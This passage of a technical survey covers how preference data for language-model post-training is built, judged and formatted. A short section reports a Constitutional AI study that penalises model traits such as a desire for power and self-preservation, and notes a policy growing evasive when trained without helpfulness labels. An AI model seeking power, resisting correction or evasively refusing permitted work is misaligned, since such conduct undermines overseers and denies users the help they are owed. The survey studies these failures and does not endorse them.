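| The same, with four rollouts per unfinished node | 15.3 | 32 |

Branching from partial responses saves text because the branches share their beginnings, but rollouts can use up the saving. Repeated judging also adds calls to the model. With SPaR's five votes per verdict, the tree of revisions needs 14 × 6 = 84 calls, compared with 48 for best-of-8 with the same voting. But searches can stop early, and SPaR expanded only 3.7 nodes on average. A tree is also slower, because each level has to wait for the scores from the one above, while a server can generate eight independent responses at once.

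Few published comparisons account for all this. Kim and colleagues matched the size of the training set but not the computation used to generate it. Each expansion in their search takes 16 rollouts, so four expansions take 64, as many as the independent responses, although each rollout is shorter. The comparison of SPaR with self-rewarding also matched the number of training examples but not the computation. Ye and Ng matched the number of responses but not the extra text that the policy reads when it revises. Ye, Lin and colleagues counted arithmetic operations, which is fairer.

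*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) compares methods that don't use trees, and reports responses, judge calls, tokens and time separately. One method generates 8 responses per prompt and makes 20 judge calls, while another generates 16 and makes 16 calls. Which method uses fewer resources depends on how much each judge call requires, so a single total would hide the trade-off.

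### Branching in long tasks

Sharing the beginnings of responses saves the most work when responses are long, such as when an agent searches the web over many turns. In *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025) first have the agent complete a few runs, then branch off from random points in them. A branch requires generating half a run on average, so one full run and two branches take as much generation as two full runs but give three results. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, this method beat training on independent runs while using a quarter of the budget.

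Their method uses reinforcement learning but is closely related to step-level pairs. They prove that, when every run either succeeds or fails, comparing branches within a tree pushes the policy in the same direction as step-level DPO, with a different weight. The weight is the chance of success times the chance of failure, so it is largest where the policy succeeds half the time. They branch at random instead of using Monte Carlo tree search, which works well for building a fixed dataset but is too slow during training, when the system needs to generate many runs in parallel.

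*Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual training of large models, applies the same idea to DPO data. The pipeline breaks completed research tasks into their pivotal decisions and pairs a better and a worse continuation from the same point. For example, the model might look something up in the better continuation and answer from memory in the worse one. The pairs target known faults, including made-up sources, and prepare the model for later reinforcement learning.

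### When the judge is weak

A judge's mistakes do more damage in a search than in best-of-N sampling, because rejecting a node also discards everything that would have grown from it. If the judge has a 20% chance of dropping every good branch at each step, at least one good branch survives five steps only 33% of the time.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured this with 7-billion-parameter models. Their search generated eight candidate steps for each path and kept those that a trained verifier scored highest. The table shows the percentage of problems for which the search found at least one correct solution, minus the percentage for independent sampling. The problems are competition maths, from the easiest level to the hardest. The training data for the last column excluded problems from the hardest level.

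| Complete solutions | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 5, not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |

Search helped when it produced a single solution but fell far behind when it produced 32, even though it generated roughly eight times as much text for each complete solution. The gap was wider on hard and unfamiliar problems, where search should be most useful. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the verifier had discarded every path that could still have led to the answer. Two simple changes that made the search rely less on the verifier both helped.

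These results are about finding right answers, but a preference pipeline has the same problem, because it needs a good response to mark as chosen. Using the policy as its own judge can be even worse. When Xie and colleagues removed the reference answer from the judging prompt, their model scored a right solution to a competition problem above a wrong one only 48% of the time, no better than guessing.

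### When search is worth the cost

Search is easiest to justify when a program can check the result and the policy rarely succeeds in one attempt. For open-ended questions, where the judge is less reliable and most samples are usable, independent sampling is a better default. The pipeline in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, from October 2026, still uses four independent samples and no tree. A team can also vary the number of samples per prompt without building a tree. *BEACON* (2025) draws between 3 and 16 independent samples for each prompt, with the number determined during sampling. The average tended to fall in later rounds of training.

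A cheap compromise is to start with independent samples and search only on prompts where they all fail. Before adopting it, a team can check a few hundred prompts for these problems:

- The judge that guides the search approves many more responses than an outside judge does. The gap should be no wider for searched responses than for single attempts.
- Independent sampling solves prompts that the search fails on, which suggests that the judge is discarding good branches.
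- The search loses its lead when independent sampling gets the same number of generated tokens and judge calls.
- Most pairs come from a few prompts with large trees. Kim and colleagues avoided this by fixing the number of different prompts as well as the number of pairs.

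## Who judges, and whether one model plays every role

Apart from delta learning and a few similar methods, pipelines need a judge to decide which response to mark as chosen. The judge can be a program, a language model, a reward model or the policy itself, and its mistakes limit every method that ranks responses, not only tree search.

### Which judge suits which task

| Judge | Best suited to | Main weakness |
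|---|---|---|
| Program or known answer | Maths, code with tests, countable constraints | Sees only what it can check |
| Model applying written principles | Safety and other questions of policy | A vague principle leaves the decision to the model |
| Outside language model | Open-ended writing and advice | Passes its tastes on to the policy |
| Trained reward model | Scoring many samples cheaply | Less reliable on responses unlike its training data |
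| The policy itself | Tasks where it judges better than it writes | Can reinforce its own mistakes |

Many teams build preference pairs from checkable answers so that one round of DPO can cover both maths and poetry, although the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* reserves preferences for questions with no right answer.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a pipeline with three of these judges. When a prompt had a known answer or a constraint that a program could check, the team chose a correct response and rejected an incorrect one. Most prompts had neither, so at first a language model compared two responses in both orders, and the team kept the pair only if the verdicts agreed. Later the team switched to a reward model trained on 10,000 human-labelled examples.

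The team switched because the reward model was better at hard comparisons. The reward model picked the right response in 87% of the difficult pairs in RewardBench, a test for reward models, while the language model did so in 54%, little better than guessing. This is weaker evidence for reward models in general than it looks, because a better language model would have closed much of the gap. NVIDIA's comparison lists Gemini 1.5 Pro at 81% and a version of GPT-4 at 75%. NVIDIA also doesn't report training two policies on the same prompts and responses with different judges. *AIR* (2025) does this to isolate the judge's effect.

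In 2025 and 2026, general-purpose language models were again a common choice as judges, as with LLM-jp-4 and the judged half of Olmo 3's pairs. Manning's *Synthetic Data*, a chapter of a textbook on post-training, says that leading models are now trained so much on evaluation that they usually suffice. It recommends training a special judge mainly for highly specialized tasks or private criteria, and sending hard or sensitive cases to people. Reward models are still useful when a pipeline scores dozens of samples per prompt, as RIP does.

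### How AI labels compare with human ones

Lee and colleagues found that policies trained with AI labels did as well as those trained with human labels. They also measured how often three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 agreed with people about which of two summaries was better. The last column shows how often each model picked the same position, first or second, after the summaries were swapped.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Same position picked twice |
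|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 18% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 62.7% | 56% |

People agree with each other on 73% to 77% of these comparisons. The 78% figure may overstate how well the models judge relative to people, because Lee and colleagues tested them only on pairs where the human labeller had been confident, which are presumably easier.

Training with a much worse judge still produced a good policy. Human evaluators preferred the policy trained with the Extra-Small judge to the SFT model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the Large judge, a difference that could be due to chance. One reason may be that random labelling mistakes partly cancel out.

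A reward model's agreement with people also doesn't reliably predict how good the resulting policy will be. In summarization, reward models trained on human labels matched held-out human labels 79% of the time and those trained on AI labels 74%, yet the resulting policies were equally good. When Lee and colleagues compared two prompts for the judge, the prompt that led to the better policy led to the less accurate reward model.

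AI labels are less dependable where correctness matters. *HRLAIF* (2024) used ChatGPT as the labeller and found that people preferred the trained policy's responses more often. But ChatGPT was less accurate on some kinds of task, so the reward model trained on its labels was poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The paper proposes a hybrid method that makes the labels more reliable on those tasks.

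### One broad principle or several narrow ones

Anyone writing principles for a judge model has to decide how specific to make them. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, using five traits a model might express, including a desire for power and for self-preservation. One set of principles named the traits. The other set contained nine wordings of a single question about which response was best for humanity. For each comparison, they gave the judge one principle at random, then trained a reward model on its verdicts.

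The 175-billion-parameter reward model trained on the general principle recognized most of the traits nearly as well as the one trained on specific principles. It did worst on statements in which a model insists on its own identity, where it preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. On ordinary harmful content, it outperformed the model trained on specific principles and even one trained on human labels.

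Reward models with 52 billion parameters or fewer didn't learn the traits well from the general principle. The judge had 175 billion parameters in every case, so this result doesn't show how large a judge needs to be.

Kundu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train policies. When they added human labels for helpfulness, the policy trained on the general principle was nearly as harmless as one trained on a conventional constitution, and it expressed less desire for power. Without those labels, it became evasive after about 250 training steps. A judge that scores answers only on whether they are good for humanity may not penalize unhelpful ones.

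Sarr says these experiments show that specific principles outperform general ones. That is true for the faults the principles name, but not for harm in general. A team that knows which faults it wants to remove should name them in its principles, and can add a general principle to catch others.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) warns that a model given a general principle such as "good for humanity" fills in its meaning from training data, which may favour some perspectives in ways that are hard to notice before release. Long lists of principles have drawbacks too, since the principles overlap. *C3AI* (2025) reduced 58 of Anthropic's principles to 15 before training on them.

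### Self-Rewarding: one model writes and judges

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used a single 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as both writer and judge. They first trained it with SFT on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they had a model rate responses that people had already ranked, and kept the ratings that matched the human rankings.

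In each later round, the model wrote four responses to every new prompt and scored each response three times on a five-point scale. The responses with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair for DPO. The table gives results after the initial SFT, which the paper counts as round 1, and after two rounds of DPO.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, not corrected for length | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
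| Judge's agreement with people | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average response length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The judge improved slightly in each round without any new judging examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that judging is a form of instruction following, so a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at judging. Most of the judge's skill came from the initial judging examples, though. Without them, the fine-tuned model agreed with people only 65.1% of the time.

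The win rates are harder to interpret, because responses more than doubled in length and the benchmark's judge favours long answers. In a blind test on 50 prompts, the researchers themselves also preferred the later models. The method did little for reasoning, and accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 60.3% to 57.7% between rounds 1 and 3. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to improve reasoning by having the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole.

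The judge also gave many responses the same score, usually a 4. Yuan and colleagues removed some of the judging examples with the most common score to make this less likely. If each response independently has an 80% chance of getting a 4, all four responses to a prompt will tie 41% of the time, and those prompts produce no pair. Averaging several judgements breaks some ties, but the resulting differences may be mostly noise.

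### Meta-Rewarding: the model also judges its judgements

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) argues that Self-Rewarding trains the writer in every round but the judge only at the beginning. It adds a third role for the same model, the meta-judge. In each round, Llama 3 8B writes seven responses to each of 5,000 prompts and judges every response 11 times. For each prompt, the meta-judge then compares pairs of judgements of the response whose scores vary most. The best and worst judgements form a preference pair that trains the judge.

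The table compares this with Self-Rewarding on the same model. Both versions started with supervised fine-tuning on judging examples. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates.

| | AlpacaEval 2, Self | AlpacaEval 2, Meta | Arena-Hard, Self | Arena-Hard, Meta | Judge agrees with people, Self | Judge agrees with people, Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.9 | 22.9 | 20.6 | 20.6 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
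| SFT on judging | 25.5 | 25.5 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| Round 1 | 26.9 | 27.9 | 23.2 | 25.1 | 63.0 | 57.7 |
| Round 2 | 30.4 | 32.7 | 26.3 | 27.4 | 64.1 | 66.6 |
| Round 3 | 34.9 | 35.5 | 28.2 | 27.6 | 60.2 | 63.4 |
| Round 4 | 35.5 | 39.4 | 27.3 | 29.1 | 61.5 | 63.0 |

Meta-Rewarding trained the judge only in rounds 1 and 2, because the meta-judge had developed strong biases by then. The meta-judge preferred the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time in round 1 and 98% of the time in round 2. This trained the judge to give higher scores, and its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. When two judgements gave the same score, the meta-judge also favoured the first one shown more often, with the rate rising from 48% to 88%, even though the pipeline had tried to correct for position.

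Scores this close to the maximum leave little room to distinguish a good response from a better one. The judge was instructed to give whole numbers, but it gave scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, which partly offset this problem.

### Does the judge need its own training?

Meta-Rewarding beat Self-Rewarding, but that result is weaker evidence for explicit judge training than Sarr suggests in calling the verdict "clear". Both methods train the judge explicitly, on examples checked against human rankings, so comparing them only tests whether to continue that training with the model's own judgments.

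Meta-Rewarding's final lead over Self-Rewarding is 3.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 but only 1.8 on Arena-Hard, where each score has a margin of error of about two points. The two runs also used different length-control settings. With stricter length control, Self-Rewarding scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2 in the last round, slightly more than the 35.5 in the table. In SPaR's own runs of both methods, Meta-Rewarding led by 0.6 points on IFEval for each of two models.

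It is also unclear whether Meta-Rewarding produced a better judge. By round 4, its judge agreed with people about as often as the original model did. On pairs that each model picked from its own scored responses, GPT-4 agreed with the Meta-Rewarding judge 64.5% of the time and with the Self-Rewarding judge 64.4%. The gains also did not rise with the judge's accuracy. The round 2 judge agreed with people most often, but the data it labelled improved AlpacaEval 2 scores less than the data labelled by the much less accurate round 1 judge.

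The evidence for using the initial judging examples is better, at least for a model that starts as a poor judge. They raised Llama 2's agreement with people by almost 14 points but barely changed Llama 3's, perhaps because Llama 3 already had extensive instruction training. A team can therefore test its judge on a few hundred human-ranked responses and train it only if it does badly.

The wording of the judge's instructions can matter as much as training. Before training on any judging examples, Yuan and colleagues' model agreed with people 65.1% of the time when its instructions told it to award one point for each of five qualities, but only 26.6% when they described five levels of overall quality. The second version probably fell so far below 50% because it produced many ties, which counted as errors.

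### One model or separate models

Using one model for every role is simpler and avoids the need for permission to train on another company's outputs. Training the model to judge also seems to do little harm to its writing ability, since Llama 2 followed instructions about as well with judging examples in its SFT data as without them. Lee and colleagues improved a policy by using an identical copy of its starting version as the judge. Human evaluators preferred the improved policy to the starting version on helpfulness 66% of the time.

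When one model both writes and judges responses, training changes its judging as well as its writing, which risks a feedback loop. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that self-rewarding relies on each round improving both skills. It tries to make the training signal more reliable by making the model's internal reward models agree, though they could still agree on a wrong judgment.

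*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives theoretical guarantees for a simpler version in which a response's reward is the log-probability the model gives it. Training on that reward makes likely responses likelier. This helps if the model's most likely answer is usually its best, but it also reinforces wrong answers to which the model already gives high probability. The guarantees don't directly apply to scores the model writes out, which can differ from its probabilities.

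A separate judge can stay fixed while the policy changes, or improve on its own schedule, like SPaR's refiner. But it can do worse than self-judgement. When Meta-Rewarding replaced the model's own scores with those of a 34-billion-parameter reward model, the first round gave 24.6% on AlpacaEval 2 instead of 27.9%, possibly because the reward model favoured long responses. A stronger outside judge is still the safer default where its licence allows, because the policy's training can't corrupt it. Self-judgement makes more sense for a policy that is already among the best models available.

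### Position and length

Position bias is easy to measure by asking the judge twice, with the two responses swapped the second time. PaLM 2 Large picked the same position both times in 18% of comparisons, and in 94% of those it picked the first. When the two smaller models picked the same position twice, it was almost always the second. If a pipeline asks the judge only once and puts the responses in random order, about half of these position-biased verdicts will be wrong, which is 9% of all labels for Large and 28% for Extra-Small.

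Showing the judge responses in a fixed order is worse than randomising the order. If the same generator's response always comes first, the judge's errors from position bias all favour that generator, and the policy learns its style.

Having the judge compare each pair in both orders doubles the number of judge calls. The pipeline can then drop pairs with conflicting verdicts, as NVIDIA did, or average the judge's two probabilities, as Lee and colleagues did. If the judge gives a response a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, the average is 60%. Dropping conflicting pairs gives cleaner labels but removes many of the close comparisons. A judge that scores one response at a time avoids order effects entirely.

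Length bias affects people as well as models, so using human labels doesn't remove it. In Lee and colleagues' summarization test, the policies trained on AI and human labels wrote summaries about 23% longer than the SFT model's. When the researchers used logistic regression to estimate how evaluators would have voted if the lengths had been equal, the win rate over the SFT model fell from 71% to 59% for AI labels and from 73% to 61% for human labels. Length therefore accounted for more than half of each policy's margin above a 50% win rate.

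Meta-Rewarding corrects for length when it forms preference pairs. It treats responses with scores near the top as equally good and chooses the shortest, then rejects the longest of those near the bottom. A parameter $\rho$ sets the width of the top and bottom bands as a fraction of the score range. If scores run from 3 to 5 and $\rho = 0.4$, the chosen response is the shortest with a score of at least 4.2, and the rejected one is the longest with a score of at most 3.8.

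Correcting too strongly for length lowers quality. In the last round of Self-Rewarding, raising $\rho$ from 0 to 0.3 shortened responses from 2,063 characters to 1,806 and raised the length-controlled win rate from 34.7% to 35.8%. But the ordinary win rate fell from 36.1% to 32.0%, so some of the removed text was probably useful. NVIDIA instead had its reward model rate verbosity separately from helpfulness, so that the team could decide how much each should count.

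### Judges that favour their relatives

Preference leakage occurs when a judge scores a student model too highly because the judge is related to the model that generated the student's training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Preference Leakage* by having GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate student by SFT on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the students against one another on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

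The leakage score measures by what percentage a student's win rate under its related judge exceeds its average win rate under the two judges. For two evenly matched students, a score of 20% means that each wins 60% of comparisons under its related judge and 40% under the other. The table gives the average scores for Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, and its last column converts each score into a win rate for evenly matched students.

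| Link between the judge and the student's data | Leakage score | Win rate from related judge |
|---|---|---|
| The judge wrote the responses | 23.6% | 62% |
| A model trained on the judge's responses wrote them, same prompts | 19.3% | 60% |
| The same, different prompts | 22.3% | 61% |
| A model from the same family and series wrote them | 8.9% | 54% |
| A model from an older or newer series of the family wrote them | 2.8% | 51% |
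| The judge only labelled pairs for DPO | 5.2% | 53% |

The last row is closest to an ordinary preference pipeline with an outside judge, and the bias there is fairly small. The bias is much larger when a model related to the judge also wrote the responses that the student imitates. SynPO is exposed to this larger bias because its chosen responses imitate GPT-4 Turbo and a GPT-4 model judges AlpacaEval 2, so some of its large gain on that benchmark may be leakage.

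Much of the bias seems to come from style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' responses in a neutral style, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges rarely recognized their own students' writing when asked, but a small trained classifier identified which of three students had written a response 82% of the time. Leakage was smallest on maths questions, which have definite answers, and larger on subjective ones such as writing.

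Using a judge from another family solves this only if the two families have different preferences. Between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was close to zero for both Mistral and Qwen students. That could mean that neither judge favoured its own student, or that both favoured the same style. The score can't distinguish these cases, because it measures only disagreement between the judges.

Li and colleagues also tested corrections on human-labelled comparisons in which one response came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs. They measured bias by subtracting the judge's error rate in one direction from its error rate in the other, so zero would mean no net bias.

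| Correction | Net bias toward GPT-4's students |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge in its prompt | 18.3 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the responses | 18.7 |
| Adjusting scores using a held-out set | 7.3 |

Paraphrasing didn't help here, although neutral rewriting had helped in the other test. Adjusting the scores worked best, but a team has to collect the extra data first, and probably has to collect it again whenever it changes the judge.

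### Why a consistent judge can be consistently wrong

Suppose a judge treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. It will prefer an answer that calls 1900 a leap year to one that correctly says it wasn't. Swapping the order of the answers or asking 11 times won't change the verdict, so tests of consistency won't detect the error.

If a judge's score equals the true quality plus a constant bias $b$ and random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared error after $n$ judgements is

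$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With $b = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$, the error is 1.25 for one judgement and 0.34 for 11. It never falls below 0.25, because repeating the judgement removes only the noise.

Preference training then amplifies the bias, as it does any slight preference. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. With unlimited data and $\beta = 0.1$, DPO would raise the policy's chance of writing the longer answer from 50% to 88%. If the judge chose at random, DPO would leave the policy unchanged.

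A panel of judges helps to the extent that their errors differ. Three judges who are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes will reach the right majority verdict 90% of the time. If the three are still each right 80% of the time but are all wrong on the same 10% of pairs, with their other mistakes independent, the panel is right 87% of the time. Adding more judges with the same blind spot can never raise this above 90%. *Style over Substance* (2024) found signs that model judges share tastes in this way. Benchmarks that use them ranked leading models similarly, but their rankings didn't match those from tests with fixed answers.

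Human spot checks can find errors that all the models share, but a small random sample gives only a rough estimate of how often people agree with the judge. If they agree on 80% of 200 random pairs, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 74% to 86%. A sample this small could also miss a bias that affects only one kind of prompt.

Checking pairs where a particular bias would show is more informative. A team can pick pairs in which the chosen response is much longer, comes from the judge's own model family or contradicts a known fact, and compare the judge's error rate on them with its rate on other pairs. The checkers should look up factual claims and not know which response the judge preferred. People also favour longer responses, so some pairs should have responses of equal length, or one response padded with text that adds nothing.

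## What form the feedback should take: binary, scalar or richer

After choosing a judge, a team has to decide what kind of feedback to ask it for. A judge can compare two responses, score each one, go through a checklist or write a critique. This feedback can differ in form from the data the training method uses, though people often confuse the two. The method may need pairs, single labels of good or bad, numbers, or a ranking of several responses. The LLM-jp-4 team, for example, asked its judge for scores and then trained on pairs.

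Suppose a landlord asks for a notice telling tenants that the water will be off on Tuesday from 9 to 12. The notice must be under 100 words and give a phone number. The policy writes four versions, A to D, and the judge scores A 9 out of 10, B and C 7, and D 3. The table shows what the judge might return for each form of feedback, assuming its comparisons match its scores.

| Request | Answer | Judge calls |
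|---|---|---|
| Score each notice | 9, 7, 7 and 3 | 4 |
| Compare every pair | A beats B, C and D; B and C each beat D; B and C tie | 6, or 12 in both orders |
| Check a list of requirements | Points for each requirement | 4 |
| Write a critique | "B leaves out the phone number", and so on | 4 |

Four responses make six pairs. DPO can train a policy on the five pairs that have a winner, but the tie between B and C provides no training signal.

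Comparing every pair of responses takes more work as the number of responses grows, because *n* responses make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. *SCAN* (2025), a framework for evaluating models, scores responses separately for this reason, even though earlier research had found comparisons more reliable.

### What a binary label leaves out

DPO treats the five pairs alike, although their score gaps are 2, 2, 4, 4 and 6. If one point equals one unit of reward, the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a 0.88 chance of being preferred to B, B a 0.98 chance against D, and A a 0.998 chance against D. The pairs also don't show how good the notices are overall. Scores of 5, 4, 4 and 1 would produce the same five pairs, though none of those notices would be very useful.

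One point may not equal one unit of reward, so a team that wants to use the gaps between scores should check them against human comparisons. If people prefer the response with a two-point lead 73% of the time, two points equal one unit of reward, because $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, and one point equals half a unit.

Labelling errors reduce the information further. If either response is equally likely to be better and the label is right with probability $p$, the label carries this many bits of information about which one it is:

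$$I = 1 + p \log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A binary label carries one bit of information if it is always right and none if it is a coin flip. It carries 0.19 bits at 75% accuracy and 0.53 bits at 90%. If the errors are independent, a team needs about 28 labels at 75% accuracy to get as much information as from 10 at 90%.

A score can carry more information than a binary label. On a ten-point scale, it can carry up to 3.3 bits if the judge uses every score equally often, but judges rarely do. If a judge gives 80% of responses a 4 out of 5 and spreads the rest evenly over the other scores, each score carries at most 1.1 bits, compared with 2.3 if the judge used all five equally. Random errors lower both figures.

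### UltraFeedback

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected several forms of feedback on the same responses. They took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and drew four models at random for each prompt from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models like Alpaca 7B. The pool included different sizes of the same model family so that one writing style would appear in both good and bad responses. They also gave each model a randomly chosen principle to follow, such as honesty, to make the responses more varied. This produced 255,864 responses.

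GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It received all four responses together, with a written description of what each score meant, and gave a reason for every score. In a separate call for each response, it wrote a critique with suggestions for improvement and gave an overall score.

Averaging four whole-number scores from 1 to 5 gives 17 possible values, so ties are less common than with a single five-point score. UltraFeedback produced 340,025 pairs for training a reward model, out of a possible 383,802. Most of the missing pairs were presumably ties.

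Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the averaged scores and another on the overall scores, each mixed with other public data. The first matched human preferences 71.0% of the time across four test sets, and the second 69.9%. About three-quarters of that gap comes from one test set. GPT-4 received the four responses together only when it scored the separate aspects, which may have made those scores more consistent. The result is therefore weak evidence that splitting quality into aspects helps.

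The critiques helped uncover mistakes. Staff at the data company Argilla sorted the chosen responses by score and noticed that some had an overall score of 10 but a highly negative critique. They narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples and built their own pairs from the aspect scores instead of the overall scores. The error would have been much harder to find from the pairs alone.

Reducing several scores to one verdict also fixes how much each quality counts. *Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 random pairs from a widely used binary version of UltraFeedback. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the labels 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, but a scorer trained on safety data agreed only 45.2%. The paper argues that the labels encode a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety. But 45% is close to the 50% expected if the labels were unrelated to safety, and Cui and colleagues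 did not set out to include conversations about safety, so many of the pairs may not involve it. Keeping the four original scores would let a team give honesty more weight than helpfulness, but none of the four measures safety.

### Training on less than a pair, or more

The original DPO loss requires binary pairs and can't use scalar rewards, but some direct optimization methods can. Gallego's rDPO, for example, uses the scores of both responses to set how strongly the model should prefer one. Sarr's claim that DPO and similar methods require binary pairs, and that direct optimization can't use scalar rewards, is therefore too broad.

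Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, removed the need for pairs. Their method learns from single responses labelled good or bad. It takes its name from Kahneman and Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point and feel losses more strongly. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), which adapts KTO to another kind of language model, gives an objective equivalent to these losses for a good and a bad response:

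$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{good}} = \lambda_D\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(\Delta - z_0))\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{bad}} = \lambda_U\, \sigma(\beta(\Delta - z_0))$$

Here $\Delta$ is the same change in log-probability as in DPO. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the two models, which equals the average $\Delta$ of the policy's own responses. Training lowers the loss by raising $\Delta$ above this average for good responses and pushing it below for bad ones. With $\beta = 0.5$, $z_0 = 0.2$ and $\lambda_D = 1$, a good response with $\Delta = 0.8$ has a loss of 0.43, which falls to 0.33 if $\Delta$ rises to 1.6.

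The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ can correct for having far more labels of one kind. If a cutoff of 7 labels notices A, B and C good and D bad, tripling the weight on the bad label gives good and bad labels equal influence. This cutoff lets the team use both B and C despite their tie, but it discards the information that A scored higher. A cutoff of 8 would keep that information but treat B and C as no better than D.

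Ethayarajh and colleagues split each preference pair into one good and one bad example, and found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. It also matched DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. The results are less impressive for small models, because the earlier methods they tested, including DPO, barely improved on SFT in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The researchers conclude that no one loss is best in every setting.

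A training method can also use more information than a pair contains. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) requires the policy to separate two responses by more when their scores are further apart. In the formula given by the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\Delta_w - \beta\Delta_l - \alpha f(s_w - s_l)\big)$$

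$s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, $f$ is any increasing function, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the offset. With no offset, this is ordinary DPO. In the table, $\alpha = 0.1$, $f(s) = s$, and the policy has already separated each pair by 0.6, as in the first worked example of DPO.

| Pair | Score gap | Offset | Loss | Weight of the next update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
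| Any pair, ordinary DPO | Not used | 0 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| A over B | 2 | 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| B over D | 4 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| A over D | 6 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

On a summarization task with human-scored summaries, the method's outputs beat human-written summaries more often than DPO's did, on average. The method risks training hardest on the wrong pairs, because it emphasizes those with the widest score gaps, and Xiao and colleagues found that pairs with a terrible rejected response made worse training data. Applying a function that levels off, such as a logarithm, to the gap would limit this risk.

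### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

Most datasets contain only ratings or only comparisons, so it is hard to tell which works better. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) collected both from people for the same prompts and responses. Annotators rated each response on five qualities, including helpfulness. They then marked one response as slightly better, better or much better, and explained why. They could not call a tie. After the team removed cases where annotators disagreed too much, 7,118 pairs remained.

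The team trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench.

| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with strength as a required margin | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with strength as a weight on the loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

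Ratings and comparisons did about equally well once the comparisons included preference strength in the right way. Combining ratings and comparisons helped a little more, and extrapolating from the first of the two stages through the second raised the score to 94.1. The benchmark has only 2,985 comparisons, so differences of less than a point could be due to chance.

Preference labels and helpfulness ratings contain somewhat different information. The strength of people's preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings, but annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs where both had the same rating.

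Preference strength made no clear difference when Wang and colleagues used the comparisons for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, ordinary DPO scored 40.4, DPO with a margin 41.1 and DPO with weights 41.0, with a standard error of about 1.7. These differences are too small to support their claim that the weighted version did best and that this shows the value of preference strength. On Arena-Hard, all three versions scored about 53, slightly below the untrained model's 55.7.

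*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found much more conflict between ratings and pairwise comparisons. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated responses from 1 to 7 and separately compared them in pairs, producing both kinds of feedback for 42,000 pairs. People did the same for 500 pairs. For both GPT-3.5 Turbo and people, the two formats disagreed about 60% of the time.

| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | People |
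|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 42.0% | 40.6% |
| Tie in one format, winner in the other | 49.1% | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons comes from ties. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated most responses a 5 or a 6, which often left no winner. But even when both formats gave a winner, it was the same one only 62% of the time for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 66% for people. In one example, people who compared two responses preferred the denser one, while those who rated them separately marked it down for not following the instructions.

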